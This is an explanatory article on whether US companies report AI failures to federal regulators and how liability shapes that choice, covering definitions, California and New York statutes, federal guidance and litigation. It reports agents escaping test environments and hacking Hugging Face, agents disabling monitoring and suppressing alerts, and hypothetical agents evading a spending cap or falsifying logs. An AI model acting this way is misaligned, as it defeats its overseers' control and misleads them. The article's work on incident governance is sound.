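# Voluntary disclosure of AI failures to US federal regulators and the role of liability

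## What an AI failure report is and why liability matters

An AI failure report is a company's account of something that an AI system it built or runs did wrong, or nearly did wrong. The company usually learns of the failure first because it holds the logs. In the United States, it can often decide whether the federal government finds out. Merken and Scarcella (2026), writing for Reuters in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm.

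Companies sometimes report their AI failures voluntarily. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had filed visa applications on the State Department's live website instead of on a practice copy (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Whether the next company does the same depends partly on liability, the legal consequences a company can face for what it did or failed to do. A report is a written record of a failure, and its readers may include people who can fine the company or have a reason to sue it. With this problem in mind, White House officials urged federal agencies in November 2026 to limit companies' exposure to regulators for at least a year (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

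### Flaws, near-misses and incidents

In a hypothetical case, a company assigns an AI agent (a program that acts on its own as well as answering questions) to buy supplies and caps its spending at $10,000.

- A *flaw* is a weakness in the system or its safeguards, whether or not anything has come of it. The software checks the cap order by order, so the agent could get around it by splitting a large purchase into small ones.
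- A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. The agent drafts five orders worth $40,000 in all, and an employee happens to delete them before they go out.
- An *AI incident* is an event in which a system's behavior or failure causes harm or breaches a limit set on it. The five orders go out.
- *Voluntary disclosure* means telling a government body about a failure when no law requires it. The company writes to a federal agency about the five orders, though no statute obliges it to.

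*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions that regulators and researchers use and found that they differ on whether to include events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event only if it led to harm, as does the European Union's AI Act in its definition of a "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly did harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, mostly covers realized harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. These differences matter because a legal definition determines which events a company has to report. The five deleted orders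 could qualify for the archive but would fall outside the EU rule.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The document is a set of voluntary recommendations from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the US administration's name for advanced AI. If a supplier hid text on its web page telling a company's AI purchasing agent to order more, the agencies would not treat the extra orders as primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed them. The episode would still be an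 AI incident in the ordinary sense.

The existing cybersecurity definition of "incident" treats the computer system as the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. The problem need not involve hacking; NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorized payments and unauthorized movements of physical machinery as examples. In slides on incident response, NIST has proposed a similar distinction between attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction.

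A control incident also need not affect anyone outside the company. Many such incidents have no victim to complain or outage for a journalist to notice, so the government depends almost entirely on the company's willingness to report them.

### Who receives a disclosure

A company that discloses a failure may be telling any of four audiences, and they want different things.

The people affected need to hear quickly and know what to do. A supplier that has received five unwanted orders, for example, would want to cancel them before shipping. The public usually learns of a failure through a blog post or press statement, and the company chooses what it includes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and therefore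 gives less detail about each case.

Other AI companies want to know how a failure happened because their own systems may have the same flaw. In an oversight letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US House asked whether the company discovered an earlier set of breaches only through a review that followed a disclosure by its rival OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find its own breaches.

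A federal agency can compare reports from many companies, including details that none of them would publish. Depending on its powers, it can also respond by ordering a fix or opening a case. A report to a regulator therefore differs from a blog post or a call to a victim. NIST, NSA and CISA list coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly as separate steps, and a company can take any of them without the others.

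The distinction between notifying a victim and reporting to a regulator is harder to see when the victim is a government office. In October Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each of the agencies whose websites its models had misused, and published its account. One of those agencies was the State Department, which does not regulate AI developers and was notified because it runs a visa website. If Anthropic had notified only the State Department, part of the government would have known about the failure, but the officials responsible for overseeing AI might not have.

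CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* asks every organization that suffers a cyber incident to report it, whether or not a regulation applies. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI task force announced in October 2026, was more forceful, telling AI companies that month that reporting was "not optional". But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) pointed out that the task force's statement did not make clear what penalties or enforcement companies would face for not reporting. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such events. A White House demand puts pressure on companies but is not a statute, so a company that complies without any other legal duty to report is still disclosing voluntarily.

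### The legal terms

*Regulatory liability* is exposure to fines, orders or other action by a government agency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella note that this could cover a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The maker of the buying agent would risk FTC action if it had advertised a hard spending cap while knowing the agent could get around it.

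*Private liability* is exposure to lawsuits by people or companies who say they were harmed, such as a supplier that shipped goods and never got paid. Many of these suits depend on whether the company was negligent, which roughly means that it failed to take reasonable care. A company that knew of a danger and did nothing looks much more negligent than one that had no warning.

Criminal prosecution is also possible. According to Merken and Scarcella, the Justice Department could use existing fraud and cybercrime statutes and argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. Such a case would also depend heavily on what the company knew.

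Outsiders learn what a company knew largely through *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents. These can include engineers' messages, system logs, internal write-ups of the failure, and quite possibly the company's copy of whatever it sent to federal regulators. *Privilege* is a legal right to keep certain communications out of discovery and evidence. The best-known kind covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An engineer's memo to the company's lawyer about the spending cap may stay private, but the other side can still ask the engineer under oath when the problem was found. A company that gives a privileged memo to an outsider, including the government, usually loses the protection.

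Governments that want more reports can soften the consequences in two ways. A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects a company from stated legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. For example, the rule might bar an agency from fining a company that reports a failure within three days and repairs the flaw. *Enforcement discretion* is an agency's choice not to penalize a violation, which leaves the underlying law unchanged. Similarly, a police officer can let a speeding driver off with a warning, but a cyclist the driver hit can still sue. A safe harbor covers only the consequences written into it, so one that removes agency fines may do nothing about private lawsuits.

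### Learning against enforcement

In a useful report, the company with the buying agent would explain that the software checked each order against the cap separately, that an engineer pointed this out in March, and that the company put off the repair until the summer. It would also explain that in June the agent split a purchase into five orders, and that the alarm for unusual spending did not go off because its threshold was too high.

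Another company reading this report would learn to check total spending and might inspect its own alarms. A lawyer for the unpaid supplier would focus on the mention of March, which could help the supplier's claim.

The central difficulty with voluntary disclosure, as Hoefer states, is that the facts needed to prevent the next failure are also the facts a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor needs to establish what the company knew and when. A candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. In its letter, Rep. Casar's office asks when Anthropic learned of its models' breaches, when it first contacted the affected companies, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of the risk. Both a safety researcher and opposing counsel would want those answers.

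The company could omit the awkward details and write only that the agent exceeded its authorized spending and that corrective action is under way. That report would be safe to send, but nobody would learn anything from it.

One aim of an AI failure report is to let others learn from it. Hoefer argues that an accident reveals what failed once, while near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing. Older industries have built this into their rules. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the international aviation standard that requires no-blame investigations of near-misses, and a banking framework that uses near-miss data in risk management. But a report mostly benefits other companies and their customers, while the company that wrote it bears the legal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites some evidence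 of low compliance even with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. It suggests that reporting systems may work better where reporters share an interest in the information, or where safe harbors or other incentives reward them for reporting.

The other aim is to deter carelessness. The prospect of a fine or a lawsuit would have been a large part of the company's reason to fix the cap in March. If reporting a failure removed every consequence, a company could postpone the repair until after an accident and then report it, and the supplier's invoice would still be unpaid.

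Penalties deter badly, though, if they fall mainly on the companies that own up, because a careless company then does better by keeping quiet. How serious this problem is depends on how often failures become public anyway. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, the public has learned of recent incidents through independent research, government evaluators and the companies that rogue agents breached, as well as from the AI developers. A company that hides a failure therefore risks exposure, at least when there is a victim. The risk is much lower for a near-miss contained within the company, and outsiders can learn from such an event only if the company discloses it. GovAI recommends both trialing safe harbors for early, candid reports and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents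 and near-misses.

An agency that tries both to learn from AI failure reports and to punish companies for failures has trouble gaining trust, even if it behaves well. Its staff may sincerely promise to use reports only for learning, but a company's lawyers will still ask what happens if the next report is shocking or a new agency head is stricter, and they will edit the draft with those risks in mind. Simply giving up punishment doesn't solve the problem, because the people harmed then have reason to doubt whether the agency serves them or the company.

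In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack at all. The office may well have been right to investigate, but other companies with borderline cases will notice that an investigation followed OpenAI's report.

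In Washington, collecting AI incident reports and enforcing the law are closely linked. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which expects AI companies to report their incidents immediately. Curi and colleagues report that one of his co-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who also chairs the FTC, an agency that could bring a case over what a report contains. The October guidance also gives companies channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. NIST writes standards and does not issue fines, which should make it easier for companies to confide in, but they must also trust that their reports will stay within NIST.

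## Sorting what must be reported from what may be reported

A company that finds a failure in its AI system has to work out quickly which reports the law requires, because some deadlines are as short as a day. No single federal rule determines which AI failures must be reported, so the company has to check whether the failure falls under a rule written for something else, such as car crashes or stolen data, and then check state law. It can choose whether to report anything these laws don't require it to report.

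### Federal duties that reach AI failures

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, has required crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Under its order as revised in June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sends someone to the hospital, if the automated system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. It doesn't matter whether the software was at fault. This makes the duty easy to apply, but the order doesn't require an operator to report a robotaxi that runs a red light without crashing.

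The Food and Drug Administration's rule for medical devices is broader. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If an update makes a scan-reading program miss large tumors, and a radiologist catches the error before any patient goes home, the manufacturer probably still has to report the near-miss. The deadline shrinks to five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. These requirements apply only if the software is legally a medical device, which a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

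Securities and Exchange Commission rules require companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. They must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. A company may determine that an incident is material well after it happens, although the rules forbid unreasonable delay. The rules define a cybersecurity incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information, so a developer whose agent broke into a listed retailer might not have to file a disclosure even if the retailer did.

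All 50 states also require companies to notify people whose personal information has been exposed in a breach, and some require them to notify regulators. Federal statutes add duties for certain health and finance companies. These laws apply to AI companies as they do to any other, but they cover only certain types of information, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage without accessing any of it. Contracts can also create reporting duties. Defense contractors, for example, must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about cyber incidents affecting certain military information.

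A broader federal reporting duty is coming, though it covers cyber incidents and not AI as such. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which directs CISA to write a rule requiring companies in sectors such as energy and water to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. At the end of September 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described the rule as expected to move forward soon, with key details still uncertain. For now, companies can use CISA's voluntary form. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that CISA revised the form in November to cut duplicate questions and help analysts spot attacks that might be linked. Linking attacks is useful when the same criminals have hit several companies, but less obviously so when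 a company's own AI agent caused the incident.

### State duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026. Its reporting duty falls on "frontier developers", which are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. They must report a "critical safety incident", and the statute gives that term four meanings:

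- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

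The definition of "catastrophic risk" is itself narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists several exclusions, including harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

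The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute applies these duties to every frontier developer, and an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly interprets it the same way. Lawyers' summaries differ on who must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) limits the duty to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The confusion may come from the penalty clause, which lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. The act sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to report.

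The report itself can be short. According to the legal database Counsel Stack's copy of the code section, the state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The list does not require the developer to say when its engineers first noticed the problem or why they delayed fixing it. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 and still leave out most of what another developer would want to learn.

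These reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the federal government, so a company that files a report should assume that federal officials may read it.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's list of reportable events but requires faster reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the act also established an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law.

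| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident: mostly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception of the developer | Largely the same |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | DIGIT |
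| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws apply to the companies that build the largest models, not to the many companies that only use them. If the company with the $10,000 spending cap had bought its purchasing agent from a developer, it would not have to report to either state, whatever the agent did. Matias and Zhang object to this design, arguing that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risks depend more on their autonomy, the tools they can use and where people deploy them. They also point out that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe what goes wrong with it. In that case, the laws place the duty to report on a developer that doesn't know about the failure instead of on the company that does.

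### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but SB 53 did not cover the breach (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), even though many people would have said that OpenAI had lost control of the agents.

The statute's wording explains most of this. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The clause on model weights has the same requirement. The damage was also far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialized.

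The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that does not require harm. Getting past a technical barrier does not necessarily deceive the developer, and the developer would also have to conclude that the behavior demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were in a security evaluation, but a test of whether a model can hack is not obviously a test "designed to elicit" deception of its own developer, so the exclusion for such tests may not apply. The clause is open to dispute, and someone who works for the developer makes the first decision about how it applies.

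California had considered a broader reporting requirement. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face breach looks much more like those incidents than like anything in SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that SB 53's narrower scope was a mistake.

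OpenAI now appears to agree, at least in part. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The following month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Such an order can produce new rules and recommendations, but only the legislature can lower the threshold, because that requires changing a definition in the statute.

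The threshold lets companies choose whether to report many failures. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. This is an informed guess, and the true number could be much lower. California's law required a report only if an escape injured someone or involved serious deception.

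### The federal practices of October 2026

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that cover much of what the statutes do not. The practices range from preparation and detection through response and recovery to reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

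Whether an event is a control incident doesn't depend on harm. The operator's limits that the agent compromises can be "explicit or implicit", so a company can't argue that an event falls outside the definition because it never wrote down "do not log in to other people's servers".

The agent's uninstructed action must be "significant", the vaguest term in the definition. The agencies advise each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. For now, two companies could classify the same agent behavior differently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, whereas the guidance also includes incidents that affect no external party. A company could therefore cite the press release to justify not reporting an incident that the guidance covers.

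In a *control near-miss*, the foreseeable or imminent risk is loss of control, not injury. The term can confuse readers used to aviation, where a near-miss is typically two planes almost colliding. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has caused a control incident even if it harms nobody. If the agent had found a way out but a safeguard had stopped it, the event would have been a near-miss.

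The exclusion for behavior that an attacker caused covers planted text (prompt injection) and models intentionally backdoored, or trained to misbehave when they meet a hidden trigger. Such an event can still be an ordinary cyber incident, and the company can report it to CISA on that basis.

An agent that an attacker has hijacked can look exactly like one that has misbehaved on its own, at least from the outside. The company can tell them apart only if it has kept the right records, which is one reason the fifth practice, on collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence, matters. The company needs its instructions to the agent and everything the agent read before acting to show that an action was uninstructed, and a record of the agent's commands and connections to show how far it got. Other practices help produce these records. The agencies recommend stating each task's scope clearly and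 routing any network access through a monitored gateway. They also tell testers to look for ways an agent could persist or communicate without authorization, which Johnson explains could include leaving notes for other agents.

The agencies advise companies to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, so that nothing carries over from one test to the next. This makes evidence easier to lose, because a company that deletes the environment after each run will delete the evidence with it unless it has first copied the logs somewhere the agent can't reach. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people that May, listed evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work.

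The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. The agencies also advise the company to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to it, since the owner of a breached server may notice the breach before the developer does. The NSA says the agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices, but there is no penalty for not adopting them.

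### A harmless escape during testing

Suppose a large frontier developer is testing an unreleased agent. The developer asks the agent to fix a fault in a copy of an online store and allows it to connect only to that copy. The agent finds a badly configured server that is connected to the public internet. It uses the server to download a published software manual, fixes the fault and stops. An engineer sees the connection in the logs the next morning. The agent did not enter anyone else's system or take any private information.

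The federal sector rules don't apply because the test involved no vehicle or medical device. If the developer is a listed company, it has to consider whether investors would care about a downloaded manual, and they almost certainly wouldn't. The data breach laws don't apply either, since no personal information was exposed. Merken and Scarcella identify a gap in the existing rules for alarming behavior found in testing.

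SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send California an incident report. The developer arguably lost control of the agent for a few minutes, but nobody was injured, and the deception clause doesn't apply because the agent hid nothing. As a large developer, it must periodically send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The escape might affect those summaries, but they need not describe the particular test. New York's act is not yet in effect, and the same facts in January 2027 would probably fall below its threshold too.

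The result is different under the October practices. The agent went beyond the one site the developer had limited it to, and nobody had told it to do so. If the developer regards the action as significant, the event is a control incident, and the agencies recommend notifying the government and sharing information publicly. There is no victim to coordinate with. So the developer has two recommended reports to consider and no compulsory ones.

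Small changes to the facts can alter the result:

| What happens instead | What becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| The gateway blocks the connection | Nothing. The event is a control near-miss. |
| An outsider planted text telling the agent to connect | Nothing. The event is an attack and can go to CISA as a voluntary cyber report. |
| The agent copies patient records from a clinic | The clinic probably has to notify its patients and federal health officials. SB 53 still requires nothing from the developer. |
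| The agent shuts down equipment at the clinic and a patient is injured | The developer must report to California within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. |
| The agent falsifies its logs to hide the connection | Possibly a report to California within 15 days. |

The falsified logs are the hardest case. The agent deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, and the exclusion for tests of deception doesn't apply because the test was about repairing a store. The developer must therefore report the behavior only if it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Engineers might disagree about that, with one seeing a model that will lie to its overseers whenever it is convenient and another seeing a clumsy attempt to pass a test. If the developer accepts the second view, it files nothing, and the state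 will probably never hear about the logs unless an employee or an outsider reports them.

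## Working out the legal exposure a report creates

Before a developer voluntarily reports a failure, its lawyers will want to know who could use the report against it. Federal agencies, private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, shareholders and prosecutors all could. They can act without a report, but a report can alert them to the failure and help them prove what the company knew.

### Federal agencies

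The FTC can act against most AI developers because its authority covers most industries. If a company's report contradicts its advertising, the first result is usually an order, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. But these orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside audits, and each violation can cost the company more than $50,000.

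A sector regulator can also penalize a company for the report itself. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, failed to detect that she was underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging. The agency fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, according to the news story *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. California's motor vehicle department had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension cost Cruise far more than the fine.

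### Private lawsuits

To win its suit against the buying agent's company, the unpaid supplier has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee. A sentence in the company's report admitting that it knew of the flaw in March is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable and that the company was careless. The company can't exclude the sentence as hearsay, because the rules of evidence let each side use the other's own statements against it.

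Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as malice. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent. A report approved by a senior executive makes that connection easier to prove, since it shows that the executive knew of the danger by a certain date. The risk is greatest if the company reports a flaw, doesn't fix it, and someone is later hurt.

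In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided against Meta and Google's YouTube in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who said that her addiction to their platforms had caused a mental health crisis. The jury found that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that half the award was compensation and half was punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The award is small for companies of their size, but Bloomberg Government's *Verdict Shows Risk Facing Social Media Firms* (2026) reports thousands of other suits with similar claims.

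A report can also attract plaintiffs other than the victim. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. LASST argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, so a court may well decide LASST's loss is too indirect. The group wants an injunction against OpenAI's development practices, which could cost OpenAI more than damages would.

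### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can demand documents before they file a case, and they don't need an injured client. New Mexico's attorney general won $375 million from Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict. The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmred children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). PBS reported that jurors reviewed many of Meta's internal messages and reports on child safety and heard from whistleblowers who had left the company. Meta said it would appeal. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the two verdicts as the first in which juries held technology companies at least partly liable for such harms to young users.

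States responded quickly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In August 2026, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The attorneys general focused on how OpenAI had run the test, including its decision to switch off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

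California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that its testing is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky parts of its business.

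Several allegations in California Attorney General Bonta's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, rely on OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, its October announcement that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and even an OpenAI research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. A company lawyer reading the complaint might reasonably become nervous about publishing safety research.

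But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of telling him too little. He writes that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, described "an extensive and transparent effort" since the breach and said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

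It is hard to say how much the disclosures added to OpenAI's legal exposure. Bonta could have made his main accusations without them, since Hugging Face knew about the attack and OpenAI had already published its promises about safe testing. But the figure of 80 lets him argue that the breach was part of a pattern, and he probably could have learned that number only from OpenAI.

### Shareholders

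Investors can sue a company for misleading them about a failure. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that pure silence doesn't violate the main federal securities-fraud provision on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. The ruling gives listed companies limited protection because they regularly publish statements about their risks, and omitting a failure can make those statements misleading.

In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its legal staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and the company said nothing publicly until a newspaper reported the flaw that October. Meanwhile, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told investors in its quarterly filings that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and a federal appeals court allowed the suit to continue in 2021. Alphabet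 later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it.

A shareholder suing over an escaped agent would have to argue by analogy with such cases and show that the escape mattered to investors. Many escapes wouldn't matter to them. But the subject has become more pressing for AI developers because Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive. A company that has already reported a type of failure to an agency can hardly tell investors only that such a failure might happen.

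### Prosecutors

Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. This applies even if the statement is voluntary and not under oath, so a company that volunteers a report has a legal duty to tell the truth in it. Leaving out a fact is less clearly criminal, because prosecutors generally have to show that the company had a duty to disclose it, but the legal risk is much greater if the omission makes what the report does say misleading.

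*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what Cruise told the car safety agency after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The morning after the crash, Cruise employees gave the agency a summary that didn't mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also omitted the dragging. It sent the agency the full video the same day, but it never corrected the report and left the dragging out of another one ten days later.

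Cruise admitted to providing a false record with the intent to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it complied with the terms for three years. Cruise had a legal duty to report the crash, so the case doesn't directly settle what would happen to a voluntary reporter. But it shows that a company can give an agency all the facts and still commit a crime in the written summary.

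Staying silent can also be a crime if the government is already investigating. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier Uber breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, and no one told the FTC. In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction and of concealing a felony.

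### Losing privilege by telling the government

In California's federal courts, the leading case on whether privilege survives a disclosure to the government concerns the rights to Superman.

Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and film producer working with the heirs of Superman's creators, asked federal prosecutors to investigate a former employee who had taken documents from his office. At his request, the prosecutors subpoenaed the documents and promised in a letter not to give them to outsiders unless a law or court order required it. Toberoff handed them over unredacted. DC Comics, which was suing him, immediately asked for the same documents.

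*In re Pacific Pictures* (O'Scannlain, 2012), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Toberoff had given up the privilege against everyone and that the prosecutors' letter did not preserve it. His being the victim of the alleged crime made no difference, and neither did the subpoena he had received, because he had complied willingly.

Toberoff had asked the court to accept *selective waiver*, which would let someone show a privileged document to the government and still keep it from everyone else. One federal appeals court, which covers Minnesota, Missouri and five other states, accepted the idea in 1978 because it worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them. By 2012 nine other appeals courts had rejected it, and O'Scannlain's court became the tenth. He reasoned that privilege exists to make clients candid with their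 lawyers, and that encouraging candor with the government is a different goal, which Congress could pursue. At least two of the courts had left open whether a confidentiality agreement might change the result, but O'Scannlain's court ruled that it would not.

An AI developer in San Francisco therefore can't safely rely on a cover letter to protect its lawyers' analysis if it sends that analysis to a federal agency. Even if some courts would accept selective waiver, the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue.

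Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits the loss of privilege. Giving a privileged document to a federal agency exposes other documents on the same subject only if the company waived the privilege intentionally and fairness requires a court to consider the documents together. The company can also avoid the problem by writing a new, factual account for the agency that leaves out its lawyers' opinions. It loses little by doing this, because privilege never covered the facts.

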